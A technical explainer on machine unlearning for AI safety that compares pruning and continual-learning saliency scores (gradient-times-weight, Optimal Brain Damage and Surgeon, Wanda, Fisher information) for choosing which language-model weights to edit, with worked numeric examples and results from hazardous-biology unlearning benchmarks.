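# Choosing Which Weights to Edit for Safety with Saliency Scores from Pruning

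## Removing one behaviour by changing a few weights

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. People may ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data still carries traces of it. AI safety researchers later adopted the same tools. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) discusses using them on dual-use knowledge, such as biology or computer security that helps both defenders and attackers, and warns that removing this knowledge can have side effects.

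One family of methods scores every weight in the model by how much it matters to the unwanted behaviour, then changes only the weights with high scores. Researchers borrowed most of these scores from network pruning, which makes networks smaller, and from continual learning, which teaches a network new tasks without wiping out old ones.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. The model's knowledge lies in how the weights act together, and no weight is labelled "virology" or "grammar", so it is hard to find the right ones to change.

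The loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For a language model, it is usually the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next word, so text that the model predicts well has a low loss. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. If the slope for a weight is 0.5, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. This estimate holds only for small changes, with all other weights held fixed. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

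Unlearning needs two collections of examples. The forget set holds examples of the behaviour or knowledge to remove, and the retain set holds examples of what the model should go on doing as before. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, set four conditions for success: the model's answers on the forget set should change substantially, the change should carry over to paraphrases, answers on the retain set should stay similar, and the whole procedure should cost less than retraining. A survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had trained on everything except the forget set. Nobody can afford to build that model for a large language model, so in practice people aim at a substitute:

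$$\text{minimise} \quad L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The forget loss $L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set. Its simplest version is the training loss with the sign flipped. Minimising it is called gradient ascent, because each step aims to increase the training loss on the forget set.

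### Hazardous biology as an example

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to weapons work. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. To check for loss of other knowledge, they used MMLU, a general-knowledge test that *ICCU* (2026) describes as roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The forget set was biology papers from the PubMed database, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. Their method, CUT, pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards that of a novice and holds it steady on the retain set. They compared CUT with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights.

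| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 65.5 | 58.5 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 45.2 |
| After SCRUB | 45.2 | 53.7 |
| After SSD | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| After CUT | 29.3 | 57.0 |

The last row shows a successful edit by these two measures. SSD is the only one of the four methods that picks individual weights with a saliency score (a Fisher score, borrowed from continual learning), and here it gained 10 points of forgetting but lost 17 points of general knowledge. This result comes from a single tuning of one method, but it shows that a saliency score does not guarantee a precise edit.

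Li and colleagues found that CUT also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which its row doesn't show because the MMLU score averages 57 subjects. Looking only at the hazard score can also be misleading. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent lowered the hazardous biology score from 63.6% to 24.0%, but it also lowered MMLU from 57.7% to 26.9%. The model was close to guessing on both tests, so it had not forgotten biology in particular. The paper's own method lowered hazardous biology to 27.3% and left MMLU at 56.5%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports the same pattern with other methods and concludes that a low hazard score alone is insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

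Many edits of this kind already change only part of the model. Li and colleagues updated three neighbouring layers. *GROM* (2026) edits one weight matrix in a single middle layer, chosen by convention, and the edited model scored 29% on hazardous biology and 55% on MMLU. Saliency scores could instead provide a stated reason for choosing each individual weight.

### From scores to an edit

The version of the procedure that most later work builds on comes from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, who worked on image models. They took the name "weight saliency" from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. With the forget and retain sets in hand, they compute the gradient of a loss on the forget set once, at the original weights, and use its absolute value as the score. A threshold γ then turns the scores into a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight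 that the edit may change and a 0 for each weight that it must leave alone:

$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right| \ge \gamma, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

If a toy model has four weights whose slopes on the forget set are 0.9, −0.1, −0.6 and 0.02, and the edit may change half of them, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0. The selected share is the fraction of ones in the mask. Papers often call it "sparsity" instead, but they use the term in opposite senses. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) use it for the fraction that may change, whereas in *WAGLE*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), a lower sparsity means that more weights change. The selected share is larger than "a few weights" suggests. Fan and colleagues set the threshold at the median, which selects half of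 the network, and Jia and colleagues got their best results on language models by selecting 80% to 95% of the weights.

The edit itself is usually masked fine-tuning, that is, further training in which each step is multiplied by the mask:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, (m \odot \nabla L)$$

where η is the step size, $L$ is now the combined forget-and-retain loss, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask leaves the objective as it was and only blocks some weights from responding to it. Other edits set the selected weights to zero or shrink them. Afterwards the researcher measures forgetting and damage, as in the biology example.

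A masked edit can work well even if the saliency scores add nothing, because the forget loss was well designed or because changing fewer weights disturbs the network less, whichever weights they are. To test whether the scores help, the researcher repeats the edit with a random mask, which has the same number of ones in randomly chosen places, and keeps everything else the same. Habbati and colleagues did this with the SalUn mask on a small image classifier. The saliency mask, the random mask and no mask left equal amounts of information about the forgotten class inside the network. Fan and colleagues had seen a difference in image generation, where random masks gave noisier pictures and harmed classes that the model was meant to keep. Since the result varies between experiments, it is unclear whether a paper's scores helped if it omits this control.

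### Reasons for freezing the other weights

People give three reasons for restricting an edit, and each is a hypothesis.

The most common argument for editing only a few weights is that it does less collateral damage. Fan and colleagues appeal to modularity, the idea that a large network splits to some extent into parts that can be updated separately. If hazardous biology sits mostly in one part, an edit confined to that part should spare the rest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, object that evaluations of the trade-off between forgetting and retention have been too weak to establish this. The claim does have support in some settings. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studied models that handle images and text, found that confining the edit to layers picked by a causal test improved both forgetting and retention, while editing random layers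 caused forgetting only as retention collapsed. The benefit also depends on the model, because if two abilities share the same weights, no score can find a set that affects only one of them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed, and found a better trade-off in models that held their knowledge more separately.

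The second reason for editing only a few weights is to save computation, though masks over individual weights mostly don't reduce running time. *SIMU* (2025) calls restricted updates "highly parameter-efficient", which is true of the number of weights changed. But on a standard image task, Fan and colleagues needed 2.66 minutes with their mask and 2.64 minutes for the same method without one. Jia and colleagues spent about 4 minutes computing a mask for a seven-billion-weight model, and the unlearning run then took 30 minutes with or without it. Masking saves no time here because the selected weights are scattered through every layer, so the computer still has to calculate the whole gradient before the mask discards part of it. Freezing whole layers does save memory, and Li and colleagues relied on that to edit a model with 34 billion weights.

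The third hope is that removal will last. Unlearned knowledge often comes back after a little further training or a clever prompt, which suggests that the edit only hid it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that edits should target the stage where the model looks up a fact, because an attacker may find another way to extract a fact that still reaches the later layers. The best evidence that location matters comes from Boglioni and colleagues, who trained invented people's personal details into weights they had chosen beforehand. When they gave a simple gradient method the location of those weights, it erased the details thoroughly, and the removal withstood attempts to reverse it. The existing methods they tested did well on outputs but mostly changed the wrong weights. These results suggest that editing the right weights can make removal last, but that current methods are poor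 at finding them. The experiment also stored the details in a preset 5% of the weights, and an ordinary model might not store its knowledge so neatly.

### Three questions about a weight

Pruning and continual learning are natural places to look for scores because researchers in both fields already needed to estimate, with little compute, how much the loss depends on each weight.

Pruning aims to remove weights without harming a network's performance. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla removed "unimportant" weights from a network, expecting it to learn faster and perform better on new data. They used second derivatives of the loss to judge importance. A pruning score estimates how the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. The user deletes the weights with the lowest scores and keeps the rest.

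Continual learning requires identifying which weights must not change. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose task A abruptly, because training on B overwrites weights that A needed. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) penalised moving each weight away from its old value, with a stronger penalty for weights that mattered more to task A. When they applied the same penalty strength to every weight, the network kept much of task A but could not learn task B properly, whereas setting the strength by importance let it do both.

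A safety edit should target weights that matter to the behaviour being removed but not to the rest of what the model does, which takes two measurements where the older fields could manage with one. A weight that helps the model read English will score equally high on virology papers and Wikipedia. Habbati and colleagues saw something like this in their classifier, where the masks for different forgotten classes overlapped heavily, so the scores were mostly finding weights that matter to any class. A score computed without the forget set can instead miss the weights that matter to the hazard. Jia and colleagues chose weights by size alone, a standard pruning rule, and then unlearned hazardous biology with a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The hazard score fell only from 64% to 57%, and general knowledge survived well, largely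 because the model had unlearned so little. Their own score, which uses both sets, brought the hazard score down to 32% and kept MMLU at 55%, compared with 45% with no mask. They didn't test a random mask on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of weights.

Pruning scores are also designed for deleting weights, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them slightly. One common score multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss at that weight. A weight of 0.001 with a slope of 5 scores 0.005, and a weight of 2 with a slope of 0.01 scores 0.02, so the second looks four times as important. That is a sensible estimate of the effect of deletion, but adjusting each weight by 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.05 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, which reverses the ranking. Whether the scores suit their third use therefore depends on two things that experiments can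 check: whether a score separates the forget set from the retain set, and whether it predicts the effect of the change that the edit actually makes.

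## Scores that predict the cost of deleting a weight

The direct way to find out how much the loss depends on a weight is to set the weight to zero and measure the loss again. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) called this measurement the oracle and carried it out on an image classifier by removing its 4,224 feature maps, the outputs of its individual filters, one at a time. Testing every weight in a language model with seven billion weights would take seven billion runs, so pruning researchers estimate the change in loss instead. Most of their scores come from one formula and differ in which terms they keep. The choice of terms matters for safety edits because a term that is close to zero in pruning can be large on a forget set.

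### One formula for the change in loss

Let $d$ be a list of changes to the weights, with one entry per weight, and let $g$ be the gradient. For small changes, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\theta + d) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

The slope term, $g^\top d$, multiplies each weight's slope by its change and adds up the results. The curvature term corrects for slopes changing as the weights move. $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as that weight moves. The off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ is the rate at which the same slope changes as weight $j$ moves, which describes how the two weights interact. The formula leaves out higher-order terms.

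Deleting weight $i$ means setting $d_i = -\theta_i$ and every other change to zero. The formula becomes

$$\Delta L_i \approx -g_i\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii}\theta_i^2$$

If a weight is 0.5 and the loss has a slope of 0.02 and a second derivative of 1 with respect to it, the slope term is −0.01 and the curvature term is 0.125, so deleting the weight should raise the loss by their sum, 0.115. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) derived several common pruning scores by dropping different parts of this sum.

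### Keeping the slope

Without the curvature term, only $-g_i\theta_i$ remains, and its absolute value is the gradient-times-weight score. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives the same score by multiplying each weight $\theta_i$ by a switch $c_i$, so that setting $c_i = 0$ deletes the weight. Testing each deletion separately would be as slow as the oracle, so *SNIP* lets $c_i$ vary continuously between 0 and 1 and takes the derivative of the loss with respect to $c_i$ at $c_i = 1$. By the chain rule, this derivative equals $g_i\theta_i$, an identity that *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out in full. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all the weights.

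Lee, Ajanthan and Torr designed the score for untrained networks with random weights. They took the absolute value because they reasoned that a connection with a strong effect on the loss in either direction would be useful to later learning. In a trained model, a safety edit also needs the sign, which predicts whether deletion will raise or lower the loss. Suppose a weight of 2.0 has a slope of −0.05 on the forget set. Its score is 0.10, and deleting it should raise the forget loss by that amount, which is what the editor wants. If the slope is +0.05 instead, the score is still 0.10, but deletion should lower the forget loss by 0.10 and make the model better at the hazardous material.

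Molchanov and colleagues compared signed and absolute changes in loss as pruning scores and got better accuracy with absolute changes. Pruning is meant to preserve the network's behavior, so a change in either direction counts against deleting a weight. This reason for discarding the sign doesn't apply when the goal is to delete weights that support hazardous behavior.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages over examples before or after taking the absolute value. Suppose a weight of 1.0 has a slope of +0.3 on one example and −0.3 on another. Averaging first gives a score of zero because the slopes cancel. Taking absolute values first, as Molchanov and colleagues did, gives a score of 0.3. They noted that the average slope tends to zero as training converges, while the average absolute value stays proportional to the spread of the slopes across examples, which they found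 more informative. Averaging first estimates the change in average loss, while taking absolute values first estimates how much deletion would change the loss on individual examples. Two papers that both report a gradient-times-weight score may therefore rank the weights differently.

In image networks, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found significant agreement between true importance and first-order estimates, which ignore curvature.

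### Keeping the curvature

Le Cun and colleagues made the opposite choice in Optimal Brain Damage. They assumed that training had converged, so the weights sat at a local minimum of the loss. Every slope is zero there, and the slope term disappears. They also dropped the interactions between weights, because even their network of about 2,600 weights had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries. (For seven billion weights the number is about $5 \times 10^{19}$.) What remains is the curvature score:

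$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii}\theta_i^2$$

Computing only the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing the gradient, if the software supports it. Molchanov and colleagues found their version 30 times slower than the gradient-times-weight score, although they thought a better implementation could reduce the extra time to 50%. Researchers today usually approximate $h_{ii}$ from first derivatives. For a language model, this approximation is closely related to Fisher information.

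If we also assume that every weight has the same curvature $h$, then $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta_i^2$ ranks the weights in the same order as their magnitude $|\theta_i|$. The magnitude score requires no derivatives or examples, so its ranking is the same for every forget set. Laurent and colleagues showed another way to arrive at this score. Deleting a large weight is a long step, which makes a local estimate less reliable, so Laurent and colleagues added a penalty proportional to $\theta_i^2$ to each score. As the penalty grows, the ranking from any score approaches the magnitude ranking.

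The following example uses four weights to show how much assuming equal curvature can change the result. All slopes are zero, so the curvature score is the entire predicted increase in loss from deleting a weight.

| Weight | Value | Second derivative | Deletion cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Magnitude ranks the weights B, C, D, A from lowest to highest. The second derivative reverses that order to A, D, C, B, and deletion cost ranks them A, D, B, C. Pruning the two smallest weights removes B and C, at a predicted deletion cost of 0.175, whereas removing A and D would have a predicted cost of only 0.05. A safety edit instead changes the highest-ranked weights. If it may change only one, magnitude selects A, the second derivative selects B, and deletion cost selects C.

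The second derivative alone is a sensible score when the editor moves every weight by the same amount instead of deleting it. For a move of 0.1, the predicted rise in loss is 0.05 for B, 0.005 for C, 0.0003 for D and 0.00005 for A. B matters most because it has the largest second derivative.

### Letting the other weights compensate

Optimal Brain Damage predicts the cost of deleting one weight while all the others stay where they are. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, worked out how low the cost could go if the other weights moved to make up for the loss. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also starts from a minimum, but it uses the whole Hessian. It fixes $d_q = -\theta_q$ for the deleted weight $q$ and chooses the remaining changes so that the curvature term is as small as possible. The score and the changes are

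$$s_q = \frac{\theta_q^2}{2[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad d = -\frac{\theta_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1}e_q$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian and $H^{-1}e_q$ is its column for weight $q$. If the weights don't interact, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $1/h_{qq}$, and the score reduces to the one from Optimal Brain Damage.

Suppose two weights receive nearly the same input and both equal 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for each weight, and their mixed second derivative is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting either weight would increase the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9, which compensates for most of the deleted weight's contribution and lowers the estimated increase to 0.095.

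Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions between weights in every problem they examined. One problem used a network of nine weights trained on exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, and further training did not repair the other two.

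Computing the full inverse is impractical for a large model, so SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, applies the same idea to one layer at a time. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) uses SparseGPT, SNIP and Wanda scores to restore safety in pruned models that handle images and text. It computes each score separately on safety data and ordinary data.

Without its compensating update, this kind of score doesn't match the effect of the deletion. In the two-weight example, the score is 0.095, but zeroing the weight and leaving the other unchanged raises the loss by 0.5. On a forget set, compensation also defeats the editor's purpose, since the surviving weights would restore the behaviour that the deletion was meant to remove. A low score there may only mean that other weights could easily compensate, so the behaviour may still depend on the weight as the model stands.

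### Measuring the change in a layer's output

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, a score that needs no derivatives. A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, deleting it changes that output by $-W_{ij}x_j$ on each token (a word or piece of a word), where $x_j$ is the value of the input. Squaring this change, adding it up over all the tokens in a sample of text and taking the square root gives

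$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input $j$ over the sample. The score is the size of the weight times the typical strength of its input.

The input matters because some signals inside large language models are about 100 times as strong as the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, while a weight of 1.0 on an input of 1 contributes 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight, although it contributes ten times as much.

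Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report a more extreme case in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed "super weights", a few individual weights that earlier researchers had found by tracing unusually strong signals, and the perplexity of the language model OLMo-1B rose 3,663-fold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 8.2. In five other models, they chose the weights by magnitude instead, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. The comparison isn't clean, because the models differed and some may have no super weights, but the result does show that a very large weight can be dispensable.

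Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. Suppose the error is the squared change in the layer's output instead of the change in the model's loss. This error is zero before any edit, which is its minimum, so the slope term vanishes without any assumption about training. The error is also exactly quadratic in the weights, so there are no higher-order terms to neglect. Its curvature for weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, so the curvature score is proportional to the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues derive the same result from SparseGPT's formula by dropping the interactions between inputs. For a single deletion, the Wanda score gives the exact size of the change in the layer's output.

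The Wanda score uses the layer's output as a stand-in for the loss, so it is the same whether later layers amplify a change or are unaffected by it. Like any score computed on the forget set alone, it is also high for weights that handle ordinary English when the forget set consists of biology papers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only the tokens of the model's response, not the user's prompt, because unsafe behaviour arises while the model generates text. This makes the score more specific to what the model does, but it still doesn't distinguish weights that push the response towards harm from those that push it towards refusal.

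Wanda scores from different layers are also hard to compare, because they measure changes in different outputs. Sun and colleagues rank weights only against other weights that feed the same output, and Si and colleagues standardise the scores within each part of the network. A single threshold for the whole model, like the one SalUn uses, would mostly select weights from layers with strong signals.

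Wanda needs only one forward pass, and Sun and colleagues report that computing it can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's score. It may also select many of the same weights as a gradient-based score such as SNIP. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that keep a language model from answering harmful requests. The selections made by Wanda, SNIP and their own method overlapped by more than 60%. With about 30% of the weights selected, random selections would overlap by about 30%. Both Wanda and SNIP multiply by the weight's size, which could explain some of the overlap.

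### Where the estimates go wrong

Deleting a weight is rarely a small change to its value. Le Cun and colleagues compared the loss their scores predicted with the measured loss as they removed more and more weights. The two agreed until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the network, after which the measured loss was higher than predicted. They attributed this to interactions between weights and to the higher-order terms their scores neglect, which grow as the deleted weights get larger.

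Pruners can limit this error by taking smaller steps. Laurent and colleagues split the deletion into as many as 140 rounds and recomputed the scores before each one, which sharply reduced the increase in loss. Something similar may hold for safety edits. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model, in one pass, unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 11.2%, but its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 2.70. Removing about as many weights in repeated rounds reduced unsafe responses to 1.17% and kept usefulness at 7.13. The repeated version also searched for the best parts of the network to prune, so the improvement can't be attributed to smaller steps alone.

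The local approximation behind these scores is also likely to be less accurate for safety edits than for pruning. Pruners delete the lowest-scoring weights, where the predicted changes are tiny and the approximation is most likely to hold. A safety editor deletes the weights that score highest on the forget set, where the formula predicts the largest changes. The order of the top weights may still be useful, but there is little reason to trust the predicted size of the effect.

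Because weights interact, adding their individual scores can mispredict the effect of deleting them together, even if each score is correct. In the earlier two-weight example, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, so the scores predict an increase of 1.0 for deleting both. The full curvature term gives 1.9, because neither weight is left to compensate for the other. If the interaction entry were −0.9 instead, deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.1. Scores computed one weight at a time therefore underestimate the importance of groups of weights that compensate for each other. If a hazardous ability is stored redundantly, its weights can rank too low to be included in the mask.

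The assumption that slopes are zero causes the most trouble on a forget set, but it is doubtful even in ordinary pruning. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained image networks and that adding the slope term significantly improved some scores. *WoodFisher* (2020) reports that including the term could help even in a fully trained image classifier.

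Zero slope on the training data as a whole doesn't imply zero slope on each part of it. Suppose hazardous biology makes up 1% of the training text, the retain set represents the other 99%, and the model sits exactly at the minimum of its total loss. The weighted slopes must then cancel:

$$0.01\, g_f + 0.99\, g_r = 0$$

where $g_f$ is the average slope on the forget set and $g_r$ the average slope on the retain set. Any slope that remains is 99 times as large on the forget set, with the opposite sign. The retain set can therefore be close to its own minimum while the forget set is far from one.

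Weight A from the table, for example, has a value of 2.0 and a second derivative of 0.01, so its curvature score is 0.02. Suppose the second derivative is the same on the forget set but the slope there is −0.05. The slope term then adds 0.10, which brings the predicted rise in forget loss to 0.12. Optimal Brain Damage leaves out the slope term, so it would miss five-sixths of this rise. On retain data, if the slopes really are close to zero, a gradient-times-weight score that averages the slopes first is also close to zero for every weight, so it misses the rise in loss from curvature.

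Laurent and colleagues kept both the slope and curvature terms. When they pruned 95.6% of an image classifier's weights in rounds, without retraining between rounds, the loss changed by 1.95 on average with the curvature score and by 1.22 with both terms. The early rounds had moved the network away from its minimum, so the slopes were no longer zero. An unlearning run also moves a model away from its minimum, so a score computed before the run can become outdated during it.

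Another option is to make the slope term zero. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) does this for the retain loss by removing the part of each unlearning step that points along the retain gradient, so only the curvature term and smaller corrections remain. This controls the direction of the whole step, so it works without deciding which weights are important. It protects the average retain loss only to first order, and a large step can still increase it through the curvature term.

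### Edits that do not delete

The expansion can also predict the effect of other edits if the researcher puts their changes into $d$. Halving a weight means $d_i = -\theta_i/2$. Compared with deletion, this halves the slope term and quarters the curvature term. Because the two terms shrink by different factors, the weights can rank in a different order than they do for deletion, even though both edits move each weight towards zero.

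In gradient ascent on the forget set, one step of size $\eta$ is $d_i = \eta g_i$. To first order, weight $i$ then raises the forget loss by

$$g_i d_i = \eta g_i^2$$

The weight's own size no longer appears in the formula. Ranking by $g_i^2$ gives the same order as ranking by $|g_i|$, the score Fan and colleagues used in SalUn. Their score therefore matches the first step of a gradient-ascent edit better than SNIP, magnitude or Optimal Brain Damage does. The match weakens over a long run because the slopes change. The formula for the forget loss also doesn't account for any increase in loss on the retain set.

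To test whether large weights are good ones to train, Subramanian and colleagues froze all but the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B and trained the model on school science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights, from the type of layer that contains most of the largest ones, raised accuracy to 64.18%. The experiment tested learning rather than unlearning, but it used the same kind of masked fine-tuning.

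## Fisher information as a score of how far a weight can move

Fine-tuning makes small changes to weights instead of setting them to zero, so a score for choosing weights should estimate the effect of a small change. Near a minimum of the loss, the second derivative gives this estimate, but it is slow to compute for every weight in a language model. Researchers usually use Fisher information instead, which needs only gradients. They use the name for several calculations, which can rank the same weights differently on a forget set.

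### The average squared gradient

A language model gives a probability $p(y|x)$ to each possible next token $y$ after a text $x$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)} \left[ \nabla \log p(y|x)\, \nabla \log p(y|x)^\top \right]$$

The outer average runs over a sample of texts. The inner one runs over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so the token that actually came next plays no part. Like the Hessian, $F$ has one row and one column per weight, and in practice people keep only the diagonal:

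$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher score $F_i$ measures how much the model's predictions change when weight $i$ moves. Martens (2014) explains why in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Moving weight $i$ by a small amount $d_i$ changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i d_i^2$. Because $d_i$ is squared, an editor can't use the score to decide which way to move the weight.

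Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "no" otherwise. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". The Fisher score is the average squared slope, $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has probability 0.99.

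### When it matches the second derivative

The loss on one token is $-\log p$, and its second derivative is

$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial \theta_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

If we average over tokens drawn from the model, the last term becomes the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero and only the Fisher score remains. The score is therefore the second derivative the loss would have if the correct tokens were drawn from the model. The real loss uses tokens from the data, and its second derivative equals the score when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

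The Fisher matrix and the Hessian also agree when the model fits every example perfectly. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) splits the Hessian into the Fisher matrix and a remainder, and shows that the remainder shrinks as the model's errors do.

A forget set can fail both conditions. The model may have learned the material only partly, and unlearning deliberately makes it predict that material badly. A second derivative can also be negative away from a minimum, while a Fisher score never is. The approximation is likely to be more accurate on retain text than on forget text, and before the edit than after it.

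Direct estimates of the second derivative can be noisy. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how unlearning changed Fisher scores and second derivatives in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They estimated the second derivatives by shifting all the weights at random and comparing gradients, which took eight forward and backward passes per batch. One unlearning method changed the Fisher scores on hazardous text by only 0.03%, but the estimated second derivatives changed by 22%. Much of that 22% is probably noise from the random shifts.

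### Elastic weight consolidation

Fisher scores came into continual learning through elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to protect task A while training on task B. It minimises

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\theta^*_A$ holds the weights after training on task A, and λ sets how much task A counts. Like Optimal Brain Damage, the penalty assumes zero slopes and no interactions. Apart from λ, it is the curvature term of the pruning expansion with $F_i$ in place of $h_{ii}$. The word "elastic" refers to the image of a spring tying each weight to its old value.

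By the same formula, a weight can move by up to $\sqrt{2c/F_i}$ if the editor accepts a rise in loss of $c$ from moving it. The table shows this distance for the four weights from the pruning example, with $c = 0.005$ and Fisher scores equal to the second derivatives.

| Weight | Value | Fisher score | Distance it can move | Deletion cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
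| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

B has the highest Fisher score and can move the least. Deleting it still does less damage than deleting C, because B is only 0.1 from zero. The Fisher score measures the damage from a step of fixed size, while the damage from deletion, $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\theta_i^2$, also depends on the weight's distance from zero.

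*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of both kinds. Fisher pruning deletes the weights with the lowest $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\theta_i^2$, while FISH Mask, a method for choosing which weights to train, ranks them by $F_i$ alone. A safety edit that fine-tunes its selected weights calls for ranking by $F_i$, and one that zeroes them or shrinks them all by the same fraction calls for ranking by $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\theta_i^2$. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the Fisher-based method in the hazardous biology comparison, picks weights by comparing Fisher scores but then shrinks each one by a fraction of its value, so its ranking leaves out $\theta_i^2$ even though the effect of the edit depends on it.

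### What the penalty protects

An EWC penalty protects the model's behaviour on the examples used to compute the Fisher scores, which for a safety edit should be retain examples. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry, computes Fisher scores on the retain set and gives the smallest updates to the weights that matter most there. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) has no retain data and computes the scores on the forget set. Used directly, these scores would hold in place the weights that the edit needs to change. The paper applies an inverse square root to the scores, which would let those weights move more, although its stated aim is to constrain important weights more strongly.

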